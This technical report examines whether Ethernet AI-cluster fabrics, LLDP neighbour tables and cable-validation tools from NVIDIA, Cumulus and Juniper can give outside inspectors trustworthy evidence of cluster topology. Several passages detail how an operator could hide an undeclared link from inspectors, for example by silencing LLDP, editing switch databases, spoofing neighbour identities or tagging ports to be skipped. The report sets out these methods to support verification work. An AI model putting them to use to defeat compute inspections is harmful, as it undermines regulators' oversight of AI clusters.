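# Ethernet AI fabrics and their controllers as witnesses of cluster topology

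## What a topology witness must prove about an Ethernet AI cluster

An Ethernet AI fabric is the network of switches and cables that connects the accelerators (mostly GPUs) in an AI cluster, so that thousands of them can work on one model at the same time. Its topology describes which port on each device is cabled to which port on another. Operators need this information to build and repair a cluster, and they run software that keeps a map of the topology.

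A regulator, or an inspector under some future AI treaty, might want to know how many accelerators a cluster joins and what else it connects to, and the operator's map is the obvious thing to ask for. A topology witness is a device or program whose statement about these connections an outsider relies on. The verifier is the outsider who has to check that statement. Unlike an engineer at the company, a verifier often can't settle doubts about the map by going to look at the rack, so the statement has to meet conditions that the engineers who wrote the software had little reason to consider.

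### The parts of the fabric

*Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro et al., 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines an AI fabric as the dedicated Ethernet back-end network between accelerators. It distinguishes this fabric from the front-end network, which carries management and storage traffic, and from links inside a server, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, which connect accelerators without using Ethernet. A map of the fabric therefore covers only one of the cluster's networks.

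Each server connects to the fabric through one or more network interface cards (NICs). Traffic between servers mostly uses RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) calls the dominant transport in Ethernet AI clusters. RoCE lets one machine write directly into another's memory without involving the receiving machine's processor.

The switches are arranged in tiers. Leaf switches connect to the servers, spine switches connect the leaves, and a message between servers on different leaves goes up to a spine and down again. (Some papers call the leaves T0 and the spines T1.) Very large clusters either add a third tier or divide the network into planes. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compares the two options for a cluster in which every GPU has its own 800 Gb/s NIC. A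 current switch has 64 ports at that speed, and three tiers of such switches can connect 65,536 NICs. If each NIC is split into eight 100 Gb/s ports, the same switch has 512 ports at the lower speed, and eight parallel two-tier fabrics, called planes, can connect 131,072 GPUs. The planes share no switches and meet only at the NICs. NVIDIA's Spectrum-X design uses the same arrangement.

Every switch runs its own operating system. Araujo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip makers, implemented their routing scheme on NVIDIA's Spectrum switches running either Cumulus Linux or SONiC. They also worked with the switch maker Arista to add it to Arista's operating system, EOS, on switches with Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip. One of their training clusters combines Spectrum-4 and Tomahawk 5 switches, so at least one production fabric mixes hardware from rival makers.

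A controller is software that collects data from many switches, often configures them, and maintains a map of the network. Cisco, for example, offers Nexus Dashboard for building, managing and observing AI networks. Much of a controller's data comes from the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP), which a device uses to announce its name and port, without authentication, to whatever is at the other end of a cable.

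Ethernet took about two-thirds of data center switch sales in AI clusters in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026). The figure measures spending on switches in one quarter, not the share of accelerators on Ethernet, and sales of the rival technology InfiniBand more than tripled in that quarter. Ethernet's lead widened in the second quarter, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*. Several suppliers share the Ethernet market. Celestica led in both quarters, with NVIDIA second and Arista and Cisco behind them.

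### Why an outsider would want the topology

Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, argued that operators should be able to prove claims about a data center's configuration and operation to third parties, first to regulators and perhaps later to other governments. This is already possible in part through attestation, which lets a processor or network chip prove cryptographically that it is genuine and has current security updates. Aarne's examples concern models and safeguards, not cabling. But cabling is also part of the configuration, and attesting individual devices does not verify it, because a genuine, fully updated chip can be cabled to anything.

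A verifier would first learn the cluster's size from the cabling, which may not match the number of accelerators in a building. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes a network at Meta that joins the GPUs of several nearby data center buildings into one RoCE fabric. A full mesh of links connects the top tier of switches in each building to the top tier in the others, and Meta can add buildings over time. Messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack, and the communication software is designed to tolerate that delay. An inspector who counted the accelerators in only one of those buildings would undercount the cluster. An inspector could also overcount, since one building can hold two fabrics with no link between them.

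The links determine which accelerators could train together, but not which ones do, because an operator can configure switches to drop traffic between two groups that share a fabric. A verifier who worries about future use may care more about the cabling than the current configuration, since configuration takes minutes to change and cabling a large cluster takes months. Undeclared links matter for the same reason, because a single cable to an outside switch can connect the declared cluster to uncounted accelerators, though one cable would be slow for heavy training traffic.

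Even with a perfect map of the fabric, a verifier must count accelerators carefully. In the eight-plane design, each accelerator's NIC occupies eight leaf ports, so a verifier who counted each port as an accelerator would overstate the cluster's size eightfold. The fabric also ends at the NIC, so the number of accelerators behind each NIC is a separate claim that needs evidence about the servers.

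### The topology as a graph, and a six-switch example

For a verifier, a topology is a graph. Its vertices are devices (switches and NICs) with numbered ports, and its edges are links. Each link is a pair of ports connected by cable, and no port belongs to more than one link. If a NIC splits into several slower ports, each counts as a separate port. Passive hardware, such as the optical shuffle-boxes that NVIDIA uses between NICs and planes, is not a vertex because it only passes light from one port to another.

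E(t) is the set of links that physically exist at time t. It can differ from the intended topology (the cabling in the operator's plan) and from the observed topology (the cabling that the devices report). For example, if a cable is plugged in at both ends but both ports are switched off, the link belongs to E(t) but no device reports a neighbour across it.

An example fabric has four leaf switches, L1 to L4, and two spines, S1 and S2. Each leaf has one link to each spine (8 links in total) and 4 ports for NICs (16 in total). Vendor A made L1, L2 and S1, and vendor B made the rest. Two of the 8 links (L1–S1 and L2–S1) connect A's switches to each other, two (L3–S2 and L4–S2) connect B's, and the other 4 connect switches from different vendors. The operator declares all of this but omits one additional cable, from L3 to a switch X.

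With a NIC on each of the 16 ports, the declared fabric has 24 links, but 25 links touch the six switches. The 24 declared links would look the same whether an idle test bench or ten thousand accelerators were behind X.

A controller that can read only vendor A's switches gets reports from both ends of 2 of the 8 leaf–spine links and from one end of the 4 mixed-vendor links. It gets no reports about L3–S2, L4–S2 or X. A controller that can read only vendor B's switches also gets reports from both ends of 2 links, one end of 4 and neither end of 2, but it can read L3, so it may record the undeclared cable.

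Real fabrics are far larger. At full size, the 131,072-GPU design of Araujo and colleagues works out to 4,096 leaves, 2,048 spines and about 2.1 million links. A map with 99.9 percent of those links correct would still have about two thousand wrong.

### Five properties of a witness's statement

A witness's statement consists of a list of links, M, and the time t that the list describes. The verifier and the operator must also agree on a scope. In the example, the scope is every link with at least one end on one of the six switches, so E(t) has 25 members. In the table, "signed" means carrying a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. The instrument in the first four rows belongs to an inspector, and the operator cannot control it.

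| Property | What has to hold | A statement that lacks only this property |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | The verifier can establish which witness issued the list and that nobody has altered it since | The instrument lists all 25 links correctly at noon today, but the list arrives unsigned in a mailbox that anyone can write to |
| True links | Every link in the list exists: M ⊆ E(t) | The instrument's signed list from noon today has the 25 links and a 26th, L4–X, that does not exist |
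| Completeness | No link or device in scope is missing: E(t) ⊆ M | The instrument's signed list from noon today has the 24 declared links and omits L3–X |
| Freshness | The time t is recent enough for the verifier's question | The instrument's signed list has all 25 links as they stood last March, and the verifier is asking about today |
| Independence | The operator cannot decide what the list contains | The operator's own controller signs a correct list of all 25 links at noon today |

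Truth and completeness refer to the statement's own time, so the list from March can be true and complete and still be of little use. When both hold, M equals E(t).

Signatures alone provide only the first property. If L3 signs a list that omits the cable to X, the verifier can confirm that L3 issued the list but can't detect the omission from the signature. The verifier can get some evidence of freshness by sending a random number that the signed reply must include, since nobody could have prepared that reply in advance. But this shows only that the signature is recent, and the links it covers could still come from last month's file.

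Completeness is harder to check than truth because it depends on what the list leaves out. A verifier can test a listed link by following the cable, and if the list is long, a random sample works well enough to detect widespread falsehood. In the example, an inspector who followed all 24 declared cables would find 24 real links and no sign of X. To find X, the inspector must check the ports that the list implies are empty, and sampling is of little use when only one link is missing. Suppose each of the six switches has 64 ports, for a total of 384. The declared links fill 32, leaving 352 supposedly empty ports, one of which holds the cable to X. An inspector who examines k of the 352 at random finds it with probability k/352, so a 95 percent chance of finding it requires examining 335 ports.

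Any path from the declared fabric to undeclared equipment must leave a declared device through a port. A verifier who can account for every port on every declared device at a given moment can therefore rule out hidden attachments to the fabric at that moment, without searching the rest of the site. The devices must include the NICs, because the planes of a multi-plane cluster connect only there, and following links from switch to switch would reach only one plane. This argument does not cover the front-end network or the links inside servers.

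When the 131,072-GPU design is built at full size, every switch port holds a declared link. A hidden cable has to replace a declared one, so the list includes a link that does not exist. Following cables could in principle expose the false entry, but a random check of one link out of 2.1 million would be unlikely to find it. A 100,000-GPU cluster in the same design would leave many thousands of ports free, so a hidden cable would not have to replace a declared one.

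Unlike the other four, independence concerns who controls the witness. A list can lack it and still be right in every line, but the verifier cannot tell this from the list. Each of the 4 mixed links in the example has one end on A's software and the other on B's, so if the two ends agree, a bug in one maker's product is an unlikely explanation. Agreement between vendors is no substitute for independence, though, because one operator holds the passwords to both switches and can make both ends agree on something false. Inspection proposals try to address this by adding a witness that the operator does not administer, such as a tap on the cable.

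### Honest mistakes and deliberate misreporting

A map's value as evidence depends on what the operator wants. The operator may want an accurate map and sometimes get it wrong, or may have a reason to misreport while administering every device that contributes to the map. The published engineering evidence is mostly about the first case, and it is easy to apply its results to the second without noticing.

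Ordinary faults can make an honest operator's cluster look suspicious. Khashab and colleagues write that a large cluster needs hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables and that a "non-negligible portion" of them malfunction, for instance because dust from the construction site gets into the connectors. Operators then disable the faulty links, so the observed topology of a new cluster falls short of the plan even when the operator is hiding nothing. Araujo and colleagues cite a study of 180,000 switches in which software bugs caused 17 percent of switch failures, and they describe a spine switch in their own network that still appeared to be up after it had stopped forwarding packets. In another incident, a faulty transceiver on a leaf switch made four links drop and recover in quick succession. The NICs and the switches recorded slightly different times for when the links went down,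 although neither record was falsified. A verifier who demanded exact agreement about every link at every second would therefore raise many false alarms.

Checking devices against one another works well for mistakes of this kind because the mistakes are mostly unrelated, and no common cause makes all the devices wrong in the same way. If a technician plugs L3's cable into the S1 port meant for L4, and L4's into the port meant for L3, then L3, L4 and S1 all report neighbours that differ from the plan. Comparing the observed topology with the intended one reveals the swap, which the operator wants to know about.

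An operator who wants to hide X is such a common cause. The operator could switch off neighbour discovery on L3's port to X, delete one line from the controller's database, or install altered software on L3. After any of these, the controller can produce a map with 24 links, all real. The operator also wrote the plan, so it has the same 24 links, and the comparison that revealed the swapped cables shows no discrepancy.

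The operator could also unplug the cable to X on the morning of an inspection and plug it back in that evening, without any device misreporting anything. Even if an inspector's own instrument issued a statement at noon that had all five properties, the verifier would learn nothing about the night. However accurate each statement is, catching this depends on how often statements are issued and whether the operator can predict when.

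A tool's record of finding miscabled links is therefore good evidence for a regulator who trusts the operator's intentions and wants to be sure of the count. A treaty inspector who does not trust the operator mainly needs to know what the operator would have to do to keep a link out of the map and whether anyone else would notice, which the record does not show.

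## LLDP: how switches learn their neighbours without authentication

The way links get into an operator's map determines how hard it is to keep one out. Much of the map starts with LLDP announcements. Each switch port sends them regularly, and the device at the other end of the cable stores them. A controller works out the cabling from the stored entries of many switches. The IEEE, the engineering body behind the Ethernet standards, maintains LLDP as standard 802.1AB. IEEE 802.1's *P802.1AB-2016-Revision*, the project page for the standard's latest revision, gives the protocol's purpose as filling databases of physical topology and discovered devices.

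### Inside an LLDP message

In the six-switch example, suppose a cable connects port 1 of leaf L3 to port 3 of spine S1. L3 sends an Ethernet frame from port 1 with the type code 0x88CC, which marks the contents as LLDP, and the destination address 01-80-C2-00-00-0E (both values are from Juniper's *LLDP Overview*). The destination is a group address rather than S1's own. The standard calls it "nearest bridge" (a bridge is a switch), and switches that follow the standard do not forward frames sent to it. OPC Foundation's *IEEE 802.1AB (LLDP)*, part of a specification for industrial networks, requires this address because it confines a message to one physical link.

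LLDP messages are evidence about cabling only because of this one-hop limit. If S1 receives L3's message on port 3, and no device in between has forwarded it, then L3 is at the other end of that cable. A relay that forwards the message unchanged invalidates this inference, a problem that later experiments with signed LLDP also had to address.

The frame contains a series of fields, each of which starts with its type and length. L3's message might look like this:

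| Field | Required? | Value in L3's message |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis ID | Yes | One of L3's hardware addresses |
| Port ID | Yes | Port 1 |
| Time to live | Yes | 120 seconds |
| System name | No | "L3" |
| Port description | No | "Uplink to S1" |
| System capabilities | No | Switch and router |
| Management address | No | The network address where a controller can reach L3 |
| Organisation-specific fields | No | Anything a standards body or vendor has defined |

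The operator can choose many of these values. Extreme Networks' *LLDPDU Frames* describes the system name as "administratively assigned", and on some Nokia equipment the port ID can be a description the user typed in. The OPC Foundation recommends a hardware address for the chassis ID so that no two devices share one, but S1 cannot check that the address in a message belongs to the sender. Organisation-specific fields let other groups extend LLDP without changing the standard. Ultra Ethernet, for example, uses them to negotiate features between the two ends of a link.

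The time to live tells the receiver how long to keep the information. Congdon (2002), in *Link Layer Discovery Protocol and MIB*, a proposal that preceded the standard, calculated it from the interval between messages and a "hold multiplier":

time to live = min(65,535, interval × hold multiplier)

Devices usually send a message every 30 seconds and use a multiplier of 4, which gives a time to live of 120 seconds, so a receiver can miss a few messages without dropping the neighbour. NVIDIA's *Link Layer Discovery Protocol* (2025), a manual page for its NVLink switches, shows these settings. A device also sends a new message immediately when something on it changes, and a port that is shutting down can send a time to live of zero, which makes the receiver delete the entry at once.

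If someone pulls out a cable, though, the entry can remain for up to two minutes under the default settings. The sender's administrator can set a longer lifetime, up to 65,535 seconds, which would keep the neighbour in the table for about 18 hours after its last message.

### Authentication in the standard and its revisions

None of the required fields is a signature. Ethernet's separate port authentication mechanism can block a port's ordinary traffic until the connected device has identified itself, but Congdon's proposal placed LLDP on the part of the port that works before then. A device could wait until authentication had finished before sending LLDP messages, though the proposal did not require this.

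The standard's drafters did consider security, but mainly the security of the stored data. IEEE's *Proposed Disposition of Ballot Comments on P802.1AB/D8* (2004) proposes adding a security section to the draft standard, covering access through SNMP (Simple Network Management Protocol), which management software uses to read and change a device's settings. The section warns that wrong values for some settings can make a device send too many LLDP messages, give them too long a time to live or stop LLDP from working properly. It recommends SNMPv3, the version with cryptographic protection, and makes the operator responsible for restricting access to legitimate users. A published edition has a clause with nearly the same title, according to a contents list from DIN, the German standards institute.

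These precautions protect the operator's records from outsiders, but a verifier has more reason to worry about the operator, who is a legitimate user under these rules and might change the records.

Later work on the standard has concentrated on capacity and management. An LLDP message originally had to fit into one Ethernet frame. IEEE 802.1's *P802.1ABdh* describes an amendment, published in 2022, that removes this limit, and Congdon and Haddock (2021) explain how it works in *IEEE P802.1ABdh Update to LSVR*. The ordinary message carries a manifest, a list of additional messages the sender has available. The receiver compares the manifest with its stored copy and requests the additional messages if the copy is out of date. This leaves room for bulky data such as certificates, but the amendment's stated aim is to carry more fields, not to authenticate them. Another amendment added data models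 in YANG, a language that newer management software uses to describe a device's settings and state.

A revision now under way merges the amendments into the main text and corrects errors. In July 2026, *Closing Plenary*, by working group chair Parsons (2026), listed draft 2.3 of the revision as in a repeat ballot. Parsons's *LMSC Consent Agenda 17 July 2026* requested approval to send the draft to RevCom, the IEEE committee that reviews standards before final approval. The request describes the revision as "not intended to provide any new functionality", so it is unlikely to add authentication.

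### How a neighbour entry travels through SONiC

Once S1 has received L3's message, the entry passes through several programs before a controller sees it. SONiC, an open-source switch operating system, is a useful example because its design documents are public. Savka (2018), in *SNMP lldpLocManAddrTable and lldpRemManAddrTable design*, described the route on the project's wiki:

1. The LLDP daemon, a background program in its own container, sends and receives the messages.
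2. The LLDP sync daemon copies the daemon's information into a table named LLDP_ENTRY_TABLE.
3. That table is in the application database (APP DB), which uses the general-purpose database Redis and runs in another container.
4. The SNMP agent keeps a local copy of the switch's data and answers requests from outside, for instance from a controller.

An administrator with full access to the switch can interfere at every step. The bluntest way is to stop the LLDP service, which takes one command on a SONiC switch. Supermicro's instructions show that requesting the neighbour table then returns an error, so anyone who looks will notice. Turning off LLDP on a single port is less conspicuous, and NVIDIA's *Link Layer Discovery Protocol* page explains how to do this on Cumulus Linux.

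The administrator can also leave LLDP running and edit the neighbour entries it produces. Redis accepts new and changed entries from any program with access to it, although the sync daemon might overwrite a manual edit at its next update. A modified sync daemon or SNMP agent that leaves out one neighbour would be more durable, and is feasible because the source code is public. The table fields that Savka lists hold port numbers, identifiers, capabilities and addresses, but no signature from the neighbour, so a program that later receives an entry cannot tell whether it was edited.

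SNMPv3's cryptography does not help here because it protects data only between the SNMP agent and the controller. It also usually relies on keys that the two share. The controller can check that a reply came from S1, but it can't prove this to a verifier, since anyone with the shared key could have produced the same reply.

### Building the six-switch map

Suppose that nobody has interfered. Every leaf uses port 1 for S1, port 2 for S2 and ports 3 to 6 for NICs, and the undeclared cable runs from port 7 of L3 to port 1 of X. On each spine, port 1 goes to L1, port 2 to L2 and so on. Leaving out the NICs, the switches have these neighbour tables, in which "1 → S1:3" means that local port 1 received a message from port 3 of S1:

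| Switch | Neighbour entries |
|---|---|
| L1 | 1 → S1:1, 2 → S2:1 |
| L2 | 1 → S1:2, 2 → S2:2 |
| L3 | 1 → S1:3, 2 → S2:3, 7 → X:1 |
| L4 | 1 → S1:4, 2 → S2:4 |
| S1 | 1 → L1:1, 2 → L2:1, 3 → L3:1, 4 → L4:1 |
| S2 | 1 → L1:2, 2 → L2:2, 3 → L3:2, 4 → L4:2 |

A controller confirms a link when it finds two entries that mirror each other. For example, L3's entry for its port 1 lists port 3 of S1, and S1's entry for its port 3 lists port 1 of L3. Sixteen of the 17 entries pair up, giving the 8 leaf–spine links. L3's entry for X has no partner because the controller doesn't collect data from X. If X's message included a management address, the controller could try to query X and continue the map from there, a method the OPC Foundation's specification uses for finding new devices. Without a password for X, the controller would learn only that X exists.

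The links to the NICs are also one-sided in a map built only from switch data. If all 16 NICs (or their servers) send LLDP messages, the leaves gain 16 entries that the controller cannot check from the other end. The complete map then has 8 confirmed links and 17 one-sided ones, which account for all 25 links in E(t). If the operator is honest and LLDP runs everywhere, the protocol finds the cable to X without anyone looking for it.

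But X is easy to overlook among the one-sided entries. The capabilities field would normally identify it as a switch, although X could announce itself as a server instead. The controller would then show five servers on L3, where the declaration lists four.

### What the two ends can reveal about each other

Comparing tables exposes many faults and careless edits. If S1 lists L3 but L3 has no entry for S1, then L3 may have stopped receiving LLDP messages, or somebody may have deleted the entry. To hide a link between two declared switches from this check, an operator has to change the record at both ends. The controller can also check for ports that appear in more than one link. A port belongs to at most one, so if L1 and L2 both list port 1 of S1 as their neighbour, at least one entry is wrong or out of date. This can happen innocently when a technician moves a cable and the old entry has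 not yet expired, so a verifier should repeat the check a few minutes later before drawing conclusions.

Without the cabling plan, this check does not catch swapped cables, because the two ends of each cable still agree. It also misses a link that neither table lists. To hide X, the operator needs only to turn off LLDP on X's end of the cable. X then sends no LLDP messages, so L3 has no neighbour to record and the controller is left with the 24 declared links. The operator hasn't changed any settings on the six declared switches, so a verifier who examined their software and configuration would find nothing wrong.

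L3 might still show port 7 as active with no neighbour, so a verifier should ask for the status of every port as well as the neighbour table. An active port without a neighbour is weak evidence by itself, because a server that does not run LLDP looks the same. Such servers are also missing from the map, so an LLDP-based count of accelerators can be too low even when the operator is honest.

Equipment that never uses LLDP on its data links leaves larger gaps. NVIDIA's NVLink switches, which join accelerators without using Ethernet, run LLDP only on their management ports, so their neighbour tables don't record the NVLink connections. Neighbour tables can also miss devices when several are behind one port. The OPC Foundation requires a switch to store at least one neighbour per port, and a switch that receives messages from more neighbours than it can store keeps the most recent one.

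An operator can also make both switches report a link that does not exist. Suppose the operator unplugs the cable between port 2 of L3 and port 3 of S2, connects L3's port to X, and configures X to send S2's chassis ID and port number. The operator then connects S2's port to a small computer that sends L3's chassis ID and port number. Each switch still records the other as its neighbour, so the controller confirms a link that is no longer there.

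In this arrangement every declared port is occupied and has a neighbour, and all six switches run genuine software that accurately records what it received. Following the cable would expose the deception. So would test traffic between L3 and S2, unless the operator replaced X and the small computer with one device that also passed the traffic along. The operator loses one of the fabric's eight leaf–spine links, or some of its capacity, but may accept this loss to gain a connection that the map doesn't show.

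### Plain LLDP on the five properties

The scores below assume a verifier who receives neighbour tables through the operator's controller and has no other evidence.

| Property | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | None | A sender can use any identity, and the stored entry contains no proof of who sent it |
| True links | Good against accidents, poor against deception | Mirrored entries are strong evidence if nobody is forging messages or editing tables |
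| Completeness | Poor | One silent device is enough to remove a link from the map |
| Freshness | Partial | Entries expire, normally after two minutes, but old messages can renew them |
| Independence | None | The operator administers the switches at both ends and the controller |

Freshness gets only a partial score because an LLDP message has no required field for a date or serial number. Someone who has recorded a message from S2 can therefore send it to L3 every 30 seconds after S2 has gone, and L3 will renew the entry each time. A verifier can't rule this out by asking S2 to return a random number, because basic LLDP has no way to request information from another device, according to Nokia's *Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP)*. Congdon's 2002 proposal included a note about numbering the messages to help detect anomalies, but Congdon was not sure how this would work.

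SONiC's detailed output gives a time for each neighbour, 8 minutes and 32 seconds in Supermicro's example. If that is the time since the switch first detected the neighbour, it could reveal a cable connected on the morning of an inspection. But the switch calculates the figure itself, and restarting the LLDP service would probably reset it for every neighbour.

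## Checking cables against a plan: tools from NVIDIA, Cumulus and Juniper

Operators find swapped cables by comparing the neighbour tables with the intended topology, which requires software in a fabric with hundreds of thousands of links. NVIDIA documents three tools that do this, one of them part of its switch operating system, Cumulus Linux. Juniper's controller, Apstra, makes the same comparison. An operator who had to show a regulator how a cluster is wired would probably start with a report from a tool like these.

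### How NVIDIA Config Manager checks a link

NVIDIA's Config Manager is a tool for setting up and running the networks of AI data centers. It takes the plan from the operator's data center infrastructure management (DCIM) system, a database of equipment and cables, which is Nautobot by default.

The operator starts a validation run for a whole site or for one device. According to NVIDIA's *Cable Validation*, the software logs in to each switch, confirms that its hostname matches the database and reads three tables. One is the LLDP neighbour table. The others are the forwarding table, which records the hardware (MAC) addresses that the switch has learned on each port, and the ARP table, which pairs network addresses with hardware addresses. The software then takes every enabled port that has a planned connection through these steps:

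1. **Inventory data.** The planned neighbour must have a name and a role in the database. If either is missing, validation stops for the whole device.
2. **Link state.** If the link is down, the software reports that.
3. **Exemption.** If the link is up and the port has a "link-state-only" tag, the link passes without any check of what is at the other end.
4. **LLDP identity.** The software compares the neighbour's device name and port with the plan, ignoring letter case.
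5. **Hardware address.** It takes the address of the planned far-end port from the database and looks for it on the right local port in the forwarding or ARP table.
6. **Port description.** For one type of GPU tray connected to Cumulus Linux switches, it checks whether the LLDP port description gives the right tray and cable lane, for example "gpu-tray-01 C1-2-L1".
7. **Classification.** The link passes if any one of the three identity checks (LLDP identity, hardware address or port description) matches. Otherwise the software reports either a wrong neighbour or a live link with no usable neighbour data.

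Accepting any one match makes sense for an honest operator. A server that doesn't run LLDP can still be matched by its hardware address, and the same component often has several names. In NVIDIA's example, A56p0, eth_r0_0 and C1-2-L1 may all refer to one physical lane.

The rule is less suitable for a verifier, because a dishonest operator needs to defeat only the weakest check. An operator can change the names and descriptions in LLDP messages and, on much network equipment, the hardware address too. If LLDP contradicts the plan but the hardware address agrees with it, the link passes, and the verifier never sees the contradiction because the report lists only failures.

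### What a clean report can leave out

A port missing from the report may have passed every check, or the software may not have checked it. When a new site starts up, the inventory often lacks the hardware addresses of the servers' fast ports, so operators use the link-state-only tag to prevent thousands of useless alarms. NVIDIA tells operators to remove the tag once the addresses are available, and warns that leaving it on "permanently hides wrong-neighbor and cable-swap errors". A second tag, "ignore", skips even the link-state check and suppresses any report of an unexpected neighbour on that port.

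If the database supports it, the software also records a status for each cable. A cable that passes with the link-state-only tag gets the status "Connected", the same as one that passes an identity check. The ignore tag leaves the old status unchanged, so a cable that passed last year can remain "Connected" after someone has moved it.

Suppose the operator of the six-switch example runs a validation while every link is up and all 16 NIC ports have the link-state-only tag. The report shows no errors, but the software has identified the neighbour on only 8 of the 24 declared links. A verifier therefore can't treat the report as confirmation of the other 16, which are the links needed for counting accelerators.

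In general, let P be the set of planned links, F the links with a reported fault and S the links whose identity the software never checked. The links that the run confirms are

P \ (F ∪ S)

This set is the planned links minus those in F or S. A verifier can get F from the report and P from the database, but needs the tags and the list of switches in the run to work out S.

That list matters because the software excludes some switches before it starts. The current version supports Cumulus Linux, NVOS (which runs on NVIDIA's NVLink switches and some of its InfiniBand switches), Arista EOS, Juniper Junos and Cisco IOS XR. It does not list SONiC or NX-OS, the system on Cisco's Nexus data center switches. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Cable Validation* listed only the first three. The operator can also limit a run by role, device type, status and tenant.

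Suppose vendor B's switches (L3, L4 and S2) run SONiC and vendor A's run Cumulus Linux. The software would check 14 of the 24 declared links: 6 leaf–spine links, 4 of them from one end only, and the 8 NIC links on L1 and L2. It would not check L3, so the cable to X could not appear in the report even if X sent LLDP messages. By contrast, if the software tries to check a switch and fails, it lists it at the top of the report.

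### Two swapped cables and one undeclared cable

Now suppose every switch runs a supported system, no port has a tag, and all the links are up. L3's cable is in port 4 of S1 and L4's is in port 3, the reverse of the plan. L3's neighbour table shows port 4 of S1 where the plan has port 3, so the LLDP check fails. The software then looks for the hardware address of S1's port 3. If each port on S1 has its own address, this check fails too, and the software reports incorrect cabling.

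Some switches, though, use a single hardware address for all their routed ports. If S1 does, and the database records that address for each port, L3's link passes the check even though the cable is in the wrong port. Checking S1's links still reveals the mistake, because port 3 should connect to L3 but connects to L4, which has a different name and address. So if S1 were one of the dropped switches, the swap could go unreported even with L3 and L4 both in the run.

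The cable to X is in port 7 of L3, which has no planned connection, so the seven steps do not apply to it. The software separately reports any LLDP neighbour on such a port as "Unexpected connection found", so X appears in the report if it sends LLDP messages.

An operator could remove this finding by putting the ignore tag on port 7 or by adding the cable to the plan, which looks more like routine maintenance. With the cable in the plan, the link would pass its checks and drop out of the report. A verifier could still find X in a copy of the database, but not in the report.

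If X does not send LLDP messages, the software reports nothing. If X and L3 have exchanged traffic, L3 has normally learned X's hardware address, and the software has read the table that contains it. But the software does not treat an unplanned address as evidence of an unexpected cable, because one port can legitimately learn several addresses. An inspector looking for X would do better to ask for the tables themselves, or for the output of a separate workflow that NVIDIA's *Connected Host Metadata* describes. This workflow combines the forwarding and neighbour tables with the host inventory to show what is connected to each port.

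### The Cable Validation Tool

NVIDIA's UFM Cable Validation Tool overlaps with Config Manager but collects its data differently. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the tool describes a central collector and agents, which are small programs that run on the switches and servers. The operator loads a plan file. The agents check their links every 10 seconds and report any change, or report every 10 minutes if nothing changes. A Config Manager run shows the cabling only at that moment, so an operator could connect X between runs. To hide X from the Cable Validation Tool, the operator would have to keep it out of the reports continuously or stop an agent, and the tool would show a stopped agent as a missing report or an unreachable device.

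The tool sorts cabling faults into these categories:

- **Wrong neighbour:** the cable goes to a different device from the one in the plan.
- **Wrong port:** the cable goes to the right device but the wrong port.
- **Unknown neighbour:** the port is up, but the tool has no information about the other end, or the device there is not in the plan.
- **Extra cable:** the tool finds a connected cable that is not in the plan.

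The swapped cables would count as wrong ports on L3 and L4 and as wrong neighbours on S1. By these definitions, the tool should also flag the cable to X even if X is silent, because port 7 would be up with no information about its neighbour. This would be an advantage over Config Manager. But NVIDIA marks the unknown neighbour, unreachable device and missing report categories as unavailable to users without administrator rights, so an inspector with an ordinary account would miss the warnings most relevant to a hidden link.

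The two NVIDIA tools also cover different switches. The list of supported Ethernet systems in NVIDIA's *Installation Notes* includes Cumulus Linux and SONiC but not Arista EOS, and all the switch models on it are NVIDIA's own. A fabric that mixed SONiC and Arista EOS would need both tools, and the verifier would have to combine two reports with different categories.

According to NVIDIA's *Setup & Validate*, the tool manages only the switches unless the operator selects an option to include servers, so by default it has no agent at the NIC end of a link. The same setup page shows the number of devices ready for validation, the total number of devices, and the number the operator has deliberately excluded. A verifier would want those figures attached to every report.

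### Cumulus's topology manager and Juniper Apstra

Cumulus Linux has a simpler checker built in. NVIDIA's *Prescriptive Topology Manager* describes a plan file, topology.dot, with one line for each cable. The line for L3's first uplink would be:

`"L3":"swp1" -- "S1":"swp3"`

Each switch compares the file with its own neighbour table whenever a link goes up or down. A port passes if the neighbour matches, fails if it does not, and gets "N/A" if no LLDP information arrives. The swapped cables fail at all four ends. Only ports in the file get a result, so port 7 of L3 gets none, whether or not X sends LLDP messages.

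Juniper Apstra keeps its plan in a "blueprint", and its LLDP table shows each port's expected and actual neighbours. Juniper's *Anomalies (Service)* shows cabling alerts for spines that lack their expected connections to leaves. Since version 6.0, Apstra also raises alerts for mismatches on "generic systems" (devices such as servers) that run its agent, according to Juniper's *LLDP Anomaly Alerts*. It keeps alert history for 30 days by default, so an inspector who visited every three months would find most of the alerts since the last visit gone.

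| Tool | Two swapped cables | Cable to X, with LLDP on X | Cable to X, without LLDP on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Config Manager | Incorrect cabling | Unexpected connection | No finding |
| Cable Validation Tool | Wrong port on L3 and L4, wrong neighbour on S1 | Extra cable or unknown neighbour | Probably unknown neighbour |
| Prescriptive Topology Manager | Fail at all four ends | No result | No result |
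| Apstra | Expected and actual neighbours differ | A discovered neighbour that an engineer can add to the plan | Nothing from LLDP |

### Plans that change to match the cables

When the plan and the cabling disagree, an engineer can move the cable or change the plan, and changing the plan is usually quicker. In Apstra, the engineer can do this with the "Update Cabling Map from LLDP" button. Once the engineer reviews and commits the changes, the expected neighbours match the actual ones. Juniper's *Fetch LLDP Data (Datacenter)* describes discovering the existing cabling as an alternative to prescribing a map when equipment is already cabled. Apstra 6.1 extended this to devices missing from the plan. According to Juniper, an engineer can display the neighbours that LLDP has discovered and add them to the blueprint with their links.

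Config Manager's manual gives similar advice about switches installed in each other's positions. NVIDIA's *New Site Bringup* recommends swapping their serial numbers and hardware addresses in the database, because this is usually faster than moving the switches or their cables.

All this is sensible for running a network, since the swapped cables at S1 do no harm while L3 and L4 each still have a link to it, and correcting the plan saves a trip to the rack. But it makes a match between plan and cabling weak evidence that the cluster follows its original design. If someone derived the plan from LLDP that morning, a match at noon shows little more than that the neighbour tables have not changed since.

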